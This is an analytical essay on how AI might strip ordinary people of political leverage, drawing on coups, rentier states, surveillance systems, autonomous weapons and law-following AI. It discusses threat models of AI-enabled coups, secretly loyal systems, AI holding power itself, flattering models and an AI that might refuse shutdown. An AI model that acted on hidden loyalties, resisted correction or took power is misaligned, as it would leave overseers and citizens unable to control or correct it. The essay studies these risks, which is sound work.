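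Governments have discussed international limits on autonomous weapons since 2013 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that already restricts landmines and blinding lasers. They decide by consensus, so a single country can block an agreement. In 2024 the United Nations General Assembly, which votes by majority, backed further talks by 166 votes to 3, with Russia, Belarus and North Korea against.

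On 21 November 2026, governments meeting in Geneva finally agreed to start drafting rules for autonomous weapons, according to *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (The Science Diplomat, November 2026). Experts have two years to produce a text, but governments have not decided whether it will be binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia also resisted binding rules.

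Even a binding text might do little to protect people from their own government. The convention covers wars between states and, since an amendment in 2001, civil wars. It excludes riots and other disturbances short of war. Unless the negotiators choose a wider scope, a government could accept every limit on autonomous weapons in battle and still use them against a crowd at home without breaching the convention.

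## The argument that AI ends the need for people

Drones now do some of the work of soldiers, and in some countries oil revenue has replaced taxes on wages. Since about 2014, several writers have argued that AI could replace soldiers, workers, taxpayers and officials all at once. People might then keep the right to vote and even live well, but they would have little left to withhold from those who govern them.

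### From soldiers to the whole economy

The American computer scientist Bill Hibbard warned in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2015, first released in 2014) that military AI could let a few people rule everyone else by force, "without needing the cooperation of citizen soldiers". He thought this was a greater long-run danger than robots shooting the wrong person. He also expected machines to do so much of the work that people might eventually earn money only by owning the machines or by enhancing their own minds.

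These changes would matter more if rulers granted political rights mainly because they needed people. Democracies have been common for only about two hundred of the roughly five thousand years that states have existed. *Tearing at the Seams* (von Knebel 2026) reviews research on why democracies spread and how automation might affect them. Von Knebel concludes that the greatest threat comes from machines replacing workers and widening inequality, and that automated armies and easier repression would add to it.

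Acemoglu and Robinson's theory helps explain why. Elites accept democracy when they would lose more by resisting it. If most people lived on state benefits, they would probably vote for heavier taxes on the rich, so elites would lose more under democracy. Elites would also gain less from it, because they would no longer need educated workers or willing conscripts. Von Knebel adds that AI might let a future dictator run an economy well from the centre, which Soviet planners failed to do because they could not process enough information.

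Von Knebel doubts that fear of revolt was the main reason elites gave up power. Part of his evidence is that countries with many privately owned guns are not noticeably more democratic. But strikers and rioters do not need guns. He also focuses on reforms that governments led or supported, leaving out revolutions. Aidt and Jensen found that revolutions abroad made reform more likely, which is better evidence and suggests that fear mattered.

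In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Drago and Laine compare a future state that lives on AI revenue to a rentier state. They argue that governments and companies invest in people because people bring in taxes and profits, or because people can threaten their hold on power. A government that earned its money from AI would have less reason to pay for schools. They expect this effect to be stronger than that of oil, because oil states still need people to run their ministries and armies, and have a reason to develop other industries before the oil runs out.

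Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues apply the argument to the economy and culture as well as the state in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). The title refers to people losing influence over all three as AI replaces them, without any sudden seizure of power. They think these systems serve people fairly well partly because the systems need people to run. For example, an ideology that ruined its followers used to die out with them, but AI systems could keep spreading it.

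### A slow drift or a coup

Nobody has to intend the outcome Kulveit and colleagues describe. A company that insists on human managers may lose business to one that lets AI decide, and a government that keeps people in every post may fall behind its rivals. Dafoe used the same kind of competition to explain why Japan had to adopt Western industry. Each AI system might do exactly what its owner asked while people as a whole lost influence. Eventually even politicians might lose influence, because they would depend on AI advice they could not check.

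*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes how a president, a general or the head of an AI company might use AI to seize power illegally. Plotters have always needed accomplices, any of whom could refuse or reveal the plot. A leader could instead rely on AI systems that obey nobody else, and a developer could sell an army systems that are secretly loyal to the developer. A small group might also keep exclusive access to the best AI for planning, hacking or weapons design.

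A coup using military AI could happen while most people still had jobs and paid taxes. Coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest of the army stood aside, so plotters might need only a small part of a country's forces. High employment is therefore little protection against a coup, and safeguards on military AI would save few jobs.

Remedies for one danger can also make the other worse. If many companies and governments have advanced AI, none can easily overpower the rest, but they may compete harder to replace people. Hibbard, who describes his instincts as somewhat libertarian, rejected a libertarian approach to powerful AI because he thought competing systems would be hard to keep safe.

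### How one loss could lead to another

An employer will not pay a person much more than it costs to have AI do the same job equally well. If AI can do an hour of bookkeeping for 50 pence, a bookkeeper who wants to earn more has to offer something extra. Kulveit and colleagues include a simple model in which wages rise and then collapse before AI can do every task, so rising pay would not prove that workers were safe. Workers can also lose leverage while still employed if their employer could replace them with AI during a strike.

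When wages shrink as a share of the economy, a government cannot raise as much by taxing them. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, use a formula from the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood for the most a government could collect from taxes on work, as a share of national output:

maximum = s / (1 + εs)

Here, s is the share of output that goes to workers, and ε measures how much taxable work shrinks when taxes rise. If ε is 0.5 and workers receive 60 per cent of output, the maximum is about 46 per cent of output. If workers receive 20 per cent, it falls to about 18 per cent.

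A government that no longer needed most people's taxes might still need people to serve as soldiers and police. Officers have sometimes refused to fire on crowds, as in Bangladesh in 2024. A government also has to be careful about harming the families its recruits come from. Machines that could watch a crowd, identify its organisers and use force would remove both restraints.

Officials and informants restrain a government less visibly. A tax inspector can overlook a poor household's debt, and a judge can read a harsh law leniently. Dictatorships also need many people to watch the rest. In 1989 East Germany's secret police had about 91,000 staff and at least 170,000 informants in a country of 16 million, or roughly one staff member or informant for every 60 people. AI could read messages and match faces without most of these people. A ruler who could control the AI might also prefer it because,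 unlike an ambitious official, it would not build its own following.

Each loss could make the next more likely. Companies that save money by replacing workers can spend some of it lobbying against rules that would slow them down. A government that gets more of its revenue from those companies has more reason to listen. It can also buy surveillance systems from them, which would make it easier to break up protests over lost jobs. People who cannot protest will find it harder to defend their right to vote. Kulveit and colleagues warn that even generous benefits could add to the problem, because people would depend on the state for their income after the state had stopped depending on them for revenue.

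### A state that lives on AI revenue

Suppose a country has ten million adults, who together earn $600 billion a year in wages, and three equally large AI companies, which together make $50 billion a year in profit. The government's only income is a 30 per cent tax on wages and a 40 per cent tax on AI profits. Over ten years, annual wages fall to $200 billion and annual AI profits rise to $600 billion. The table shows amounts in billions of dollars a year.

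| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Tax on wages | 180 | 60 |
| Tax on AI profits | 20 | 240 |
| Total revenue | 200 | 300 |
| Revenue lost if all workers strike for a tenth of the year | 18 (9%) | 6 (2%) |
| Revenue lost if one AI company leaves | 7 (3%) | 80 (27%) |
| Net effect on revenue of training that costs 12 and raises wages by a tenth | +6 | −6 |

The government has 50% more money than before, so its accounts look healthy. But a general strike would hardly affect its budget, while a single company could threaten to move abroad and take more than a quarter of that budget with it. Training that used to pay for itself now loses money.

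Voters could still do well. The average adult's wage after tax has fallen from $42,000 to $14,000. If voters raised the tax on AI profits to 80 per cent, and the companies neither left nor cut their investment, revenue would reach $540 billion. The government could then pay every adult $28,000, which would restore the old income, and have $260 billion left for everything else, more than it had before. But two-thirds of the average adult's income would come from a payment that the government could stop.

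### Jobs, wages and taxes in 2026

American employers seem to be hiring fewer office workers, but they still need people. Irwin and Brown's *1m+ missing jobs* (2026) reports a study by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US that found 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the pre-pandemic trend predicts. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The study attributes the gap to people companies never hired, and suggests AI as a possible cause. The missing jobs equal about 1 per cent of total American employment, which EconoTimes' *Revelio Labs Estimates U.S. Nonfarm Employment Rose by 37,600 Jobs in November* (2026) puts at 158.8 million.

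The timing suggests that AI is not the only cause. The job openings rate peaked at 7.5 per cent in March 2022, eight months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. It fell to 4 per cent in December 2025 but recovered to 4.6 per cent in October 2026, the highest since May 2024. *White-collar opportunities drive job openings* (Neil Irwin, 2026) reports that finance and professional services led October's openings, although AI might affect these fields early. But the hiring rate did not rise, so the openings had not yet led to more jobs.

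Slower hiring could still reduce people's leverage. Workers facing dismissal can strike together, but graduates who have not found jobs have no shared employer to strike against.

Workers' share of income has fallen, but mostly for reasons that predate AI. Kulveit and colleagues put it at a steady 60 per cent or so of American output for over a century, whereas Hibbard cited a worldwide decline over three decades. Estimates depend partly on which businesses statisticians include and how they count the self-employed. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' measure, which covers businesses outside farming, fell from about 64 per cent in 2001 to about 54 per cent in 2025, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Most of that fall came before 2012, too early for AI to have caused it.

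Governments still get most of their money from people. In the 2025 financial year, individual income taxes and payroll taxes provided about 84 per cent of US federal revenue, and corporate income tax about 9 per cent. Drago and Laine put the average corporate share in OECD countries at 11.5 per cent in 2022. They suggest watching for budgets that look more like those of Norway, which gets about 30 per cent of its revenue from oil, or Saudi Arabia, which gets 75 per cent. On the US and OECD figures, that shift has not happened. But taxes on AI engineers' salaries and on investors' gains from AI shares also count as individual income tax, so a government could come to depend on a few companies without the corporate share rising.

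### Surveillance systems in six countries

Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, studied six AI systems that governments use for policing, welfare or war. They found some of the same risky features in democracies and dictatorships, although they had expected large differences. These features include data that one agency collects and police then use for another purpose, and human checks that staff do not carry out properly.

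| Country | System | Use |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Flock Safety cameras | Reading number plates |
| Britain | Live facial recognition vans | Finding wanted people in public places |
| Netherlands | SlimmeCheck | Selecting welfare applications for investigation |
| Israel | Lavender | Marking people as possible military targets |
| China | IJOP | Flagging people in Xinjiang for police attention |
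| Russia | Sfera | Recognising faces in the Moscow metro |

A person can remain part of such a system while deciding very little. Israeli intelligence officers told *+972 Magazine* in 2024 that they had sometimes taken about twenty seconds to approve a strike on a person Lavender had marked. The army denied that it used AI to identify militants and said analysts had to check each target independently.

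So far, these systems have replaced watchers more than enforcers. Moscow police have used Sfera to find known protesters before they reached a demonstration, but officers still made the arrests. In Xinjiang, officials had to question the people IJOP flagged. Adrian Zenz and James Leibold found advertisements for about 100,000 security jobs there in roughly a year to mid-2017, as the government was expanding its surveillance. A government can also decide against such a system, as Amsterdam did after it tested SlimmeCheck and found it was still biased. Sania and colleagues chose their cases partly because enough public information existed in English, so their study cannot show how common these systems are or how many protests they have prevented.

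### What AI can do without help

AI's ability to work alone has changed much faster than employment or tax revenue. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures this ability with a "time horizon", the length of task, judged by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. It was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, and that the figure doubles about every 3.6 months. Models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation.

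Most of these tasks involve software and have answers that a computer can check. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR also asked models to design new tests for AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Much of governing, such as judging whether a complaint is fair, is closer to these last two tasks than to repairing a program. A model that fails half of its longest tasks also needs someone to check its work.

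If the time horizon kept doubling at the same rate, it would grow about tenfold in a year, to tasks that take a person almost seven working weeks. That is an extrapolation, and even if it proves right for software, other kinds of work may change more slowly. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) forecasts that AI will probably drive a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade. It bases this on estimates that the total thinking done by AI is growing more than 500 times as fast as the total done by people.

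### Will human work stay valuable?

Many economists expect new jobs to appear as old ones vanish. *Workforce in motion* (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026), a report from the consultancy McKinsey, argues that the American economy could create more jobs in the next decade than automation replaces, especially in healthcare, construction and management. It estimates that about 11 million workers (between 6 million and 16 million) may have to change occupation, and that only about one in seven of them could do so with little or no retraining. If this is right, workers as a group will keep much of their leverage, though many individuals' skills will no longer make them hard to replace.

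Ten years may not be long enough to test the argument. Korinek and the economist Joseph Stiglitz, whom Kulveit and colleagues cite, think AI differs from earlier machines because it could do nearly all kinds of mental work. A clerk who lost one job to a calculator could move to another that needed judgement. If AI can do that job too, the clerk will need work that depends on manual skill, trust or human company, and robots may take some of that as well.

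Economists have another reply, based on comparative advantage. People can gain by trading with machines that are better at everything, as long as there are too few machines to do all the work that people want done. The machines then do the work where their advantage is greatest, and people do the rest. This explains why jobs might survive, but it does not guarantee a living wage. It also does little to show that workers would keep their leverage, because an employer can ignore a strike by workers who do the least valuable tasks.

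Some people would choose a human teacher or nurse even if AI did the job better, but Drago and Laine argue that somebody still has to pay the teacher. They argue that parents without wages cannot, and a government that earns nothing from educated workers has less reason to. This argument is weaker where parents own property or can vote for school budgets.

### Can voters share the income?

An elected government needs votes even if it does not need workers. Norway, which was already a democracy when it found oil, has used the revenue to build a national fund now worth more than $300,000 per person. Drago and Laine regard Norway as a success but think few countries have such strong institutions. They also fear that a country that taxes AI heavily to support its people will fall behind rivals that do not.

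That fear may be exaggerated. Rich democracies have competed with one another for decades while spending about a fifth of their output on pensions, healthcare and other social programmes. But a small country that hosts only one AI company could not easily raise taxes on it if the company could move abroad.

Some dictators have shared oil income too. Oman and Equatorial Guinea received similar resource income per person between 1995 and 2014, just over $8,000 a year, and each had had the same ruler since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths per thousand births fell from 159 in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. Irwin and colleagues are therefore wrong to write that most people in Oman live in abject poverty.

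Drago and Laine quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who argue that rulers like Oman's provide generous benefits to buy support because they face a threat of revolt. Drago and Laine expect surveillance and cheap autonomous drones to make revolt much less threatening. AI could then give a dictator the money for benefits while removing the main reason to pay them.

A vote also has to affect what the government does. Kulveit and colleagues imagine elections continuing while ministers rely on AI to draft laws, advise which ones to pass and explain existing ones. Voters could then dismiss the ministers without changing much. Governments have not gone nearly this far, and a parliament could still insist that people write and explain its laws. This would be easier before officials lost the skills to do the work themselves. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* similarly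 argues that agreements to share power are feasible only if people work on them before AI starts to speed up research dramatically.

### Token taxes, shares and machines that refuse

Irwin and colleagues want researchers to study a tax on AI use, and governments to pass one before they lose all incentive to do so. Language models read and write text in small pieces called tokens, and companies often charge by the token. Under a 10 per cent token tax, a company that billed a customer $1 would owe the government 10 cents. The country where the customer used the AI would collect the tax, so countries without their own AI companies would benefit too.

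Companies might report too few tokens, so the cloud provider that runs the model would first try to check the count from the outside. If that failed, it would apply a standard rate based on average use and, if necessary, audit more closely with access to the model's internal workings. Irwin and colleagues admit that they have not solved the problem of people running models on their own computers. They also discuss objections that the tax could slow innovation and that the leading AI powers might block it.

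A larger weakness is that the tax would apply only to sales to final consumers, because Irwin and colleagues do not want to discourage investment in AI. They would exempt a chatbot that one business sells to another. A bank that replaced its clerks with AI might pay no tax on it, so the tax would do little to slow the loss of jobs. Even a tax with no exemptions would leave the government dependent on AI companies for revenue, as in the example above.

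Ownership might give people a stronger claim. If a public fund owned a third of the three AI companies in the example, and they paid out all their profits after a 40 per cent tax, each adult would receive $12,000 a year. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from an oil-funded investment fund since 1982. But in 2016 the governor vetoed about half of the money for the dividend, and the next year the state's supreme court ruled that legislators had to approve the payment each year, like other spending.

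Shares in people's own names are harder for a government to take away, but people can sell them. In the early 1990s Russia gave its citizens vouchers to exchange for shares in state companies. Many sold them cheaply, and a small group of businessmen soon controlled much of Russian industry. A law could forbid such sales, but people would then depend on the government to keep and enforce it. Drago and Laine would rather keep human work at the centre of the economy, because a government would still have a financial reason to invest in people.

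None of these payments would stop a coup. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose that developers train AI to refuse to help with one, that independent auditors look for hidden loyalties, and that armies buy AI from several suppliers so that no single company could control them. A machine that refused an illegal order could do part of what the tank crews did in Moscow in 1991. But soldiers decide for themselves whether to refuse, whereas whoever controls a machine's training could train it to obey, perhaps without outsiders noticing.

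## AI compared with the earlier technologies

The table applies the five comparison questions to each earlier technology and to AI, both as it is in 2026 and as it might become.

| Technology | People a ruler needed to use it | Could they refuse together? | Who could afford it? | Useful at home? | Broad taxes still needed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| War galleys | 40,000 for 200 Athenian ships | Yes, as at Samos | Cities with silver or tribute | Hardly | Partly |
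| Siege cannon | A few dozen gunners, plus an army | Seldom | Kings, princes, rich cities | Yes | Yes, more than before |
| Sailing navies | About 600 for a large warship | Yes, as at Spithead | A few rich states | Only near the coast | Yes, unless overseas gold or silver paid |
| Mass armies | Up to several million | Yes, but seldom under strict control | Industrial states | Yes, if soldiers obeyed | Yes |
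| Coal | Hundreds of thousands of miners and railwaymen | Yes | Most industrial countries | Not a weapon | Yes |
| Oil | Few for the energy it gave | Sometimes, as in Iran | States with oilfields | It paid for police and soldiers | Often not |
| Aircraft | Eight squadrons for Iraq, 1.3 million men for Germany | Seldom | States | In remote districts | Yes, for a major war |
| Nuclear weapons | About 130,000 to build the first, a handful to launch | Hardly | Nine states today | No | Yes |
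| Small drones | A crew of about three, plus infantry | Yes | States and small armed groups | Yes, mostly against armed rebels | Yes |
| AI in 2026 | Engineers, chip makers, people to check its work | Yes | Many can use it, few can build the best | Yes, mainly to watch people | Yes |
| AI that could do most work | Possibly very few | Few people would be left to refuse | Whoever owns the computers | Yes | Possibly not |

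### Losing several kinds of leverage at once

Most of the earlier technologies made rulers less dependent on one group but left them dependent on others. Cannon took away nobles' military independence, but kings had to collect more tax to pay for the guns. Oil weakened coal miners in countries that still needed soldiers and taxpayers. AI could reduce the need for soldiers, workers and officials in the same few decades, because developers can adapt similar systems to steer a drone, keep accounts or sort benefit claims.

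These groups have often made up for one another's weakness. The shah of Iran had a large modern army in 1978, but oil workers cut off his income. If soldiers, workers and officials each had an independent 30 per cent chance of blocking an order that most people hate, the chance that at least one group would block it would be about 66 per cent. That chance would fall to 51 per cent if machines replaced one group, 30 per cent if they replaced two, and zero if they replaced all three.

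AI may replace some of these groups before others. It is much better at software than at physical work, so clerks and tax officials could lose their leverage long before infantrymen do. A ruler might then pay a small force well and ignore everyone else. Soldiers who know they are the only people the ruler still needs may bargain only for themselves, as the foreign gunners of the fifteenth century did.

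### When the machines hold the power

The earlier technologies moved power from some people to others. AI systems might hold power themselves if they made important decisions that nobody could reverse.

The closest precedent for AI is the mamluk, or slave soldier. In the 1240s the sultan of Egypt bought thousands of Turkish boys and men and trained them as cavalry. They had no families or estates in Egypt, so he expected them to be loyal only to him. In 1250, after his death, they killed his son and took power, and mamluks ruled Egypt until 1517. The sultan had reduced his dependence on his subjects by depending more on the mamluks. A ruler who replaced soldiers with AI would take a similar risk. However, the mamluks had ambitions of their own from the start, while an AI system's aims would depend on how well its developers had trained it.

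People could also lose control without the machines revolting. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who fears that within 5 to 20 years nobody will understand finance, politics or science. Voters and ministers would keep their formal powers but would not know how to use them.

### The dispute of November 2026

In November 2026 the heads of leading AI companies argued in public about whether people should hand decisions to AI. Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some employees of Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, think humanity will give authority to superintelligent systems (those far more capable than any person) and in many cases should. Mills relied on unnamed people familiar with discussions inside the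 company. Supporters of this view compare it to self-driving cars, arguing that people should drive much less once statistics show that the cars are safer than human drivers.

Mills also collected past remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Amodei had said that people would want to turn "life-critical" decisions over to AI, and that democracies might eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their enemies used them first. He had also said that people should stay in charge in many cases, even if they made worse decisions. Anthropic told Axios that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

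Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. According to Castro, Amodei said society should never give up self-determination for the sake of efficiency or security. He distinguished AI that governs society from AI that completes a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Axios stood by its report.

Other executives had already spoken against a handover without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, Meta's head of AI, wrote that people should not accept one, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the idea "terrible". Amodei accused unnamed rivals of using phrases such as "human control and agency" while building much the same products as before. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's head of AI, agreed with Amodei, according to Constantin (2026), in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*.

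The executives may disagree less about what they want than about what they expect to happen. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, thinks many people in the industry expect AI to take over running governments and companies, a view he calls the "silent consensus". The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) quotes him as saying that people agree because they think it is inevitable, whether or not they think it is good. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes one such person, an employee of a large AI company who expected an AI to rule humanity and preferred a kind one. He did not want this, but he feared human extinction more.

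The comparison with self-driving cars is weak for political decisions. Nearly everyone agrees that fewer road deaths are better, and researchers can count them. People disagree about what taxes or wars should achieve, so no statistic can show that an AI would decide these questions better. Voters also lose influence over the government when they hand a public decision to an AI, which doesn't happen when they let a car drive itself.

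Amodei's distinction is useful but hard to maintain. A finance minister might ask an AI to forecast revenue, then to draft the budget, then to answer the opposition's objections. Each request is a task, but together they make up much of the minister's job. A practical test is whether people could take the work back. They would need the legal right to do so and officials who still know how to do the work.

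Competition could push companies and governments towards a handover that none of them wants, by the mechanism Dafoe described for Japan. On 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they want AI developers to agree on these limits and to have safeguards in place before each step up in capability.

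### Electricity changed armies slowly

History gives several reasons to doubt that AI will transform political power soon, or at all. *Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) compares AI with electricity. Both are general-purpose technologies, which keep improving, have many uses and work best alongside other inventions. Such technologies change almost everything an army does, but only after decades.

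The first practical electric generators appeared in the 1870s, but electricity did not transform American factories until the 1920s. Replacing a factory's steam engine with one electric motor saved little energy. The large gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building. Armed forces were also slow to adopt radio. Heinrich Hertz demonstrated radio waves in 1888, but the German air force had no complete set of radio equipment until 1938. The American navy took about fifteen years to adopt radio fully, partly because captains feared that it would let officials on land give them orders.

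The submarine, which had far fewer uses than electricity, spread much faster. The American navy bought its first modern submarine in 1900, and by 1913 every leading navy had a substantial fleet of them. Ding and Dafoe conclude that people often mistake rapid progress in a technology for rapid adoption. If AI follows electricity's timetable, counting from the advances of the early 2010s, its largest effects on military power might not come until around the 2050s.

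On this theory, AI will also widen the gap between states. Russia was the first country to jam an enemy's radio in battle, in 1904, but it had few electrical engineers and had to import important parts. In 1914 the Germans captured about 100,000 Russian soldiers at Tannenberg, where they could listen to the Russian army's radioed marching orders. Russia's submarines were much closer to Britain's standard, which suggests that general backwardness does not fully explain its failure with radio. If the theory is right, a large workforce of ordinary AI engineers will help an army more than a few brilliant researchers will.

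Ding and Dafoe acknowledge that electricity is a single case, that some AI systems can act on their own, and that new technologies may now spread faster. Of these three points, AI's autonomy matters most. Armies adopted electricity slowly because they had to train people to install and repair it, and the British army's new corps for this work had 158,000 officers and men by May 1945. An AI that could write its own software and train its users might remove much of this delay. Fewer technicians would then have skills the army could not do without.

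A ruler's power at home could also change before the army does. A government can find protesters with cameras, a list of faces and some police, as in Moscow, without reorganising its supply system or retraining its generals. The comparison with electricity is therefore more reassuring about wars between states than about repression. A delay until the 2050s would give people time to prepare but would not prevent the loss of leverage.

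### Could cheap drones and hacking arm the weak?

The Myanmar army's losses to rebel drones suggest that AI could favour people with little money. In another example, one hacker used AI agents, programs that carry out computer tasks by themselves, to breach more than a hundred company websites in October 2026, according to The Harvard Crimson.

But the same tools help defenders. *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026) describes how, in the same month, the most advanced AI systems found serious weaknesses in the internet's core infrastructure, and their discoverers disclosed these so that others could repair them. If the best systems usually find weaknesses first, their owners can fix most of them before anyone with a cheaper system can exploit them. Governments can also buy far more drones and jammers than rebels can.

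Cheap drones may help small armed groups more than the majority, and fear of saboteurs might lead a government to watch everyone more closely.

### Does an occupier still need consent?

Another objection is that robots cannot make people cooperate. Drones can destroy a village's defences, but someone still has to keep order there, and insurgents can cut power lines, block roads and kill officials. On this view, no practical number of machines could hold a hostile country unless the ruler using them was willing to kill or drive out the inhabitants. Evidence from the Vietnam War supports this objection, since heavy bombing left fewer villages with a working local government.

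The objection is strong when a ruler wants something from the population. A modern economy needs millions of people to come to work, fill in tax forms honestly and report crimes. A ruler who got most of his income from mines, power stations and computers would need to control much less. American military planners have often assumed that fighting an insurgency takes at least 20 soldiers or police for every 1,000 inhabitants. That is 200,000 for a country of 10 million, but 400 for a mine and a port with 20,000 inhabitants, and machines might do much of the work of those 400.

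Even so, a mine needs roads, and a hostile population could attack them. The ruler might find it cheaper to share some of the income than to guard every mile of road. People would then have some leverage because of the damage they could do, and no longer because of the work they supplied, but the threat of that damage would also give a ruthless ruler a reason to remove them.

### Can institutions outlast the conditions that produced them?

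Democracies have survived the loss of conditions that may have helped create them. Athens restored its democracy in 403 BC with hardly any ships, and Western voters kept their rights after mass armies disappeared. Habit, courts and the belief that governments should answer to voters can persist after any particular weapon stops being important.

But in these cases people kept other kinds of leverage. French voters who no longer served as conscripts still worked, paid taxes and could strike. Nobody has seen how a democracy behaves when its government needs almost nothing from most of its citizens. Norway is the most encouraging case, but it has industries besides oil and still taxes people's work.

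According to one theory of elections, a losing party may accept the result because the winner, having more supporters, would probably also win a civil war. An election reaches the same outcome with far less destruction. If machines did the fighting, the number of supporters would no longer predict the winner of a war, and a defeated leader who controlled the machines would have less reason to leave office.

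James Madison, who helped write the American constitution, doubted that written rules alone could restrain power. *Introducing Intelligence Age* (Ball, 2026) begins with his warning about such "parchment barriers". Madison wanted officials in each branch of government to have the means and the motive to resist the others. AI could preserve that arrangement if courts and parliaments had capable systems of their own, but not if they all relied on one supplied by the executive.

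Dictatorships have lasting weaknesses too. Subordinates tell the ruler what he wants to hear, talented people leave or keep quiet, and rivals fight over the succession. An AI adviser might give a dictator more honest reports, but AI systems can flatter too. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that agreed with users too readily. AI also does not settle who rules next. These problems might shorten a dictatorship, but they would not return power to the people if the next ruler inherited the same machines.

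### Soldiers who refuse and machines that might

Soldiers who refused orders have helped bring down several governments, but such refusals often fail. In Beijing in May 1989, Major General Xu Qinxian declined to lead his troops against the protesters in Tiananmen Square. The army removed him, other officers led his men into the city, and soldiers killed at least several hundred people.

The more units of soldiers an order depends on, the more likely it is that at least one will refuse. If each of 20 units has an independent 10 per cent chance of refusing, the chance that all of them obey is about 12 per cent. If the units are instead machines running copies of one AI model with a 10 per cent chance of refusing, either all of them refuse or none does, so the chance that they all obey is 90 per cent. Buying from five suppliers whose models behaved independently, each with the same chance of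 refusing, would lower it to about 59 per cent. Real soldiers' decisions are not independent, because they influence one another, but this can help a crowd they are ordered to suppress, since one unit's refusal encourages the next.

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that developers build AI agents to refuse illegal orders. Its main concern is "AI henchmen", agents that are loyal to the person they serve and break the law whenever that person would benefit. Fear of prison can deter an official from committing a crime for a president, but an AI henchman would obey the law only to keep its user out of trouble.

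In one example, a warden at an American prison forges a doctor's note to deny a prisoner medicine, and the prisoner suffers permanent damage to his eyesight. He can sue the warden for violating his constitutional rights. If an AI ran the prison and did the same thing, he could not sue it, because the law does not treat it as a person. The state might be immune, and the prison's medical staff would have been deceived, so he might have nobody to sue.

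O'Keefe and colleagues propose giving AI agents legal duties of their own, so that they would serve their users only within the law. Human agents already have such a duty, because they remain accountable for crimes they commit on someone else's behalf, as *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) notes. Governments could not use an AI agent in sensitive jobs unless its developer had shown that it reliably obeyed the law. O'Keefe and colleagues do not call for a general ban on government AI, partly because it could improve public services and partly because governments may need it to keep up with foreign rivals.

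Language models can read laws as people write them, which removes lawyers' earlier objection that programmers would have to translate every law into code. In a 2023 test, OpenAI's GPT-4 applied legal rules to facts correctly 82 per cent of the time, and models have improved greatly since. Making an AI obey the laws it reads is harder. O'Keefe and colleagues concede that current training methods often fail and cannot guarantee that an advanced AI will follow any particular set of rules.

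The law also has gaps. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that some actions are harmless when a person does them but harmful when AI does them at great speed or scale. A police officer may lawfully watch one man walk down a street, and an AI system that watched everyone on every street might also be lawful if legislators had never imagined such a system.

### Who would set the limits?

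If an AI can refuse orders, someone has to decide which ones it refuses. Developers already do this to some extent, but few people chose them to do it. In early 2024 Google's Gemini produced racially diverse pictures of German soldiers from 1943, and critics accused the company of building its employees' politics into the product. O'Keefe and colleagues think the law is a more legitimate limit than a company's values, because the law comes from public institutions.

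Governments may resist limits that companies set on the use of their AI. The Express Tribune (2026) describes a dispute between Anthropic and the American government over how far agencies can direct the use of AI they buy. A company that refuses to let its AI watch protesters may protect people from a bad government, but it may also overrule a good one that voters elected.

Laws are a weak limit on rulers who can change them. In March 1933 the German parliament let Hitler's cabinet make laws on its own, so an AI that followed every valid decree would have helped him. Developers could train AI to give priority to a constitution, but people disagree about what constitutions mean. Obama's lawyers disagreed about how the law applied to the war in Libya, and an AI ordered to take part would have needed to know whose interpretation to follow.

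These difficulties lead some people to want machines that always obey human commands. A soldier who wrongly refuses an order affects one unit and has to answer for it, but a mistaken AI might refuse across a whole army at once, and might also refuse to shut down. A reader commenting on *Law Following AI 1 Sequence Introduction and Structure*, an early essay on the proposal, argued that an AI that follows the law must be harder to build than one that merely accepts being switched off, since the law could require an AI to accept that.

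The two aims are partly compatible. Developers could try to build an AI that refuses to shoot at a crowd but never resists being switched off or corrected. Such an AI could refuse to take part in repression without taking power itself. A ruler could still switch it off and call in soldiers, but he would need soldiers who were willing to shoot.

The arrangement fails if the ruler can retrain the AI to obey him. To prevent that, a law could require a court or parliament to approve changes to military AI, and let independent inspectors test the AI. England's Parliament had a similar hold over the army after 1689, because it had to renew the Mutiny Act regularly. But this depended on officers who recognised Parliament's authority. Military AI would likewise need to obey the court or parliament, or people would need to be able to stop it.

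### Which precedent fits which kind of AI?

The best historical guide depends on features of AI that are still uncertain.

| If AI | Better precedent | What to expect |
|---|---|---|
| Needs many skilled people in a few places | Coal mines and war galleys | Those people gain leverage, if they can organise |
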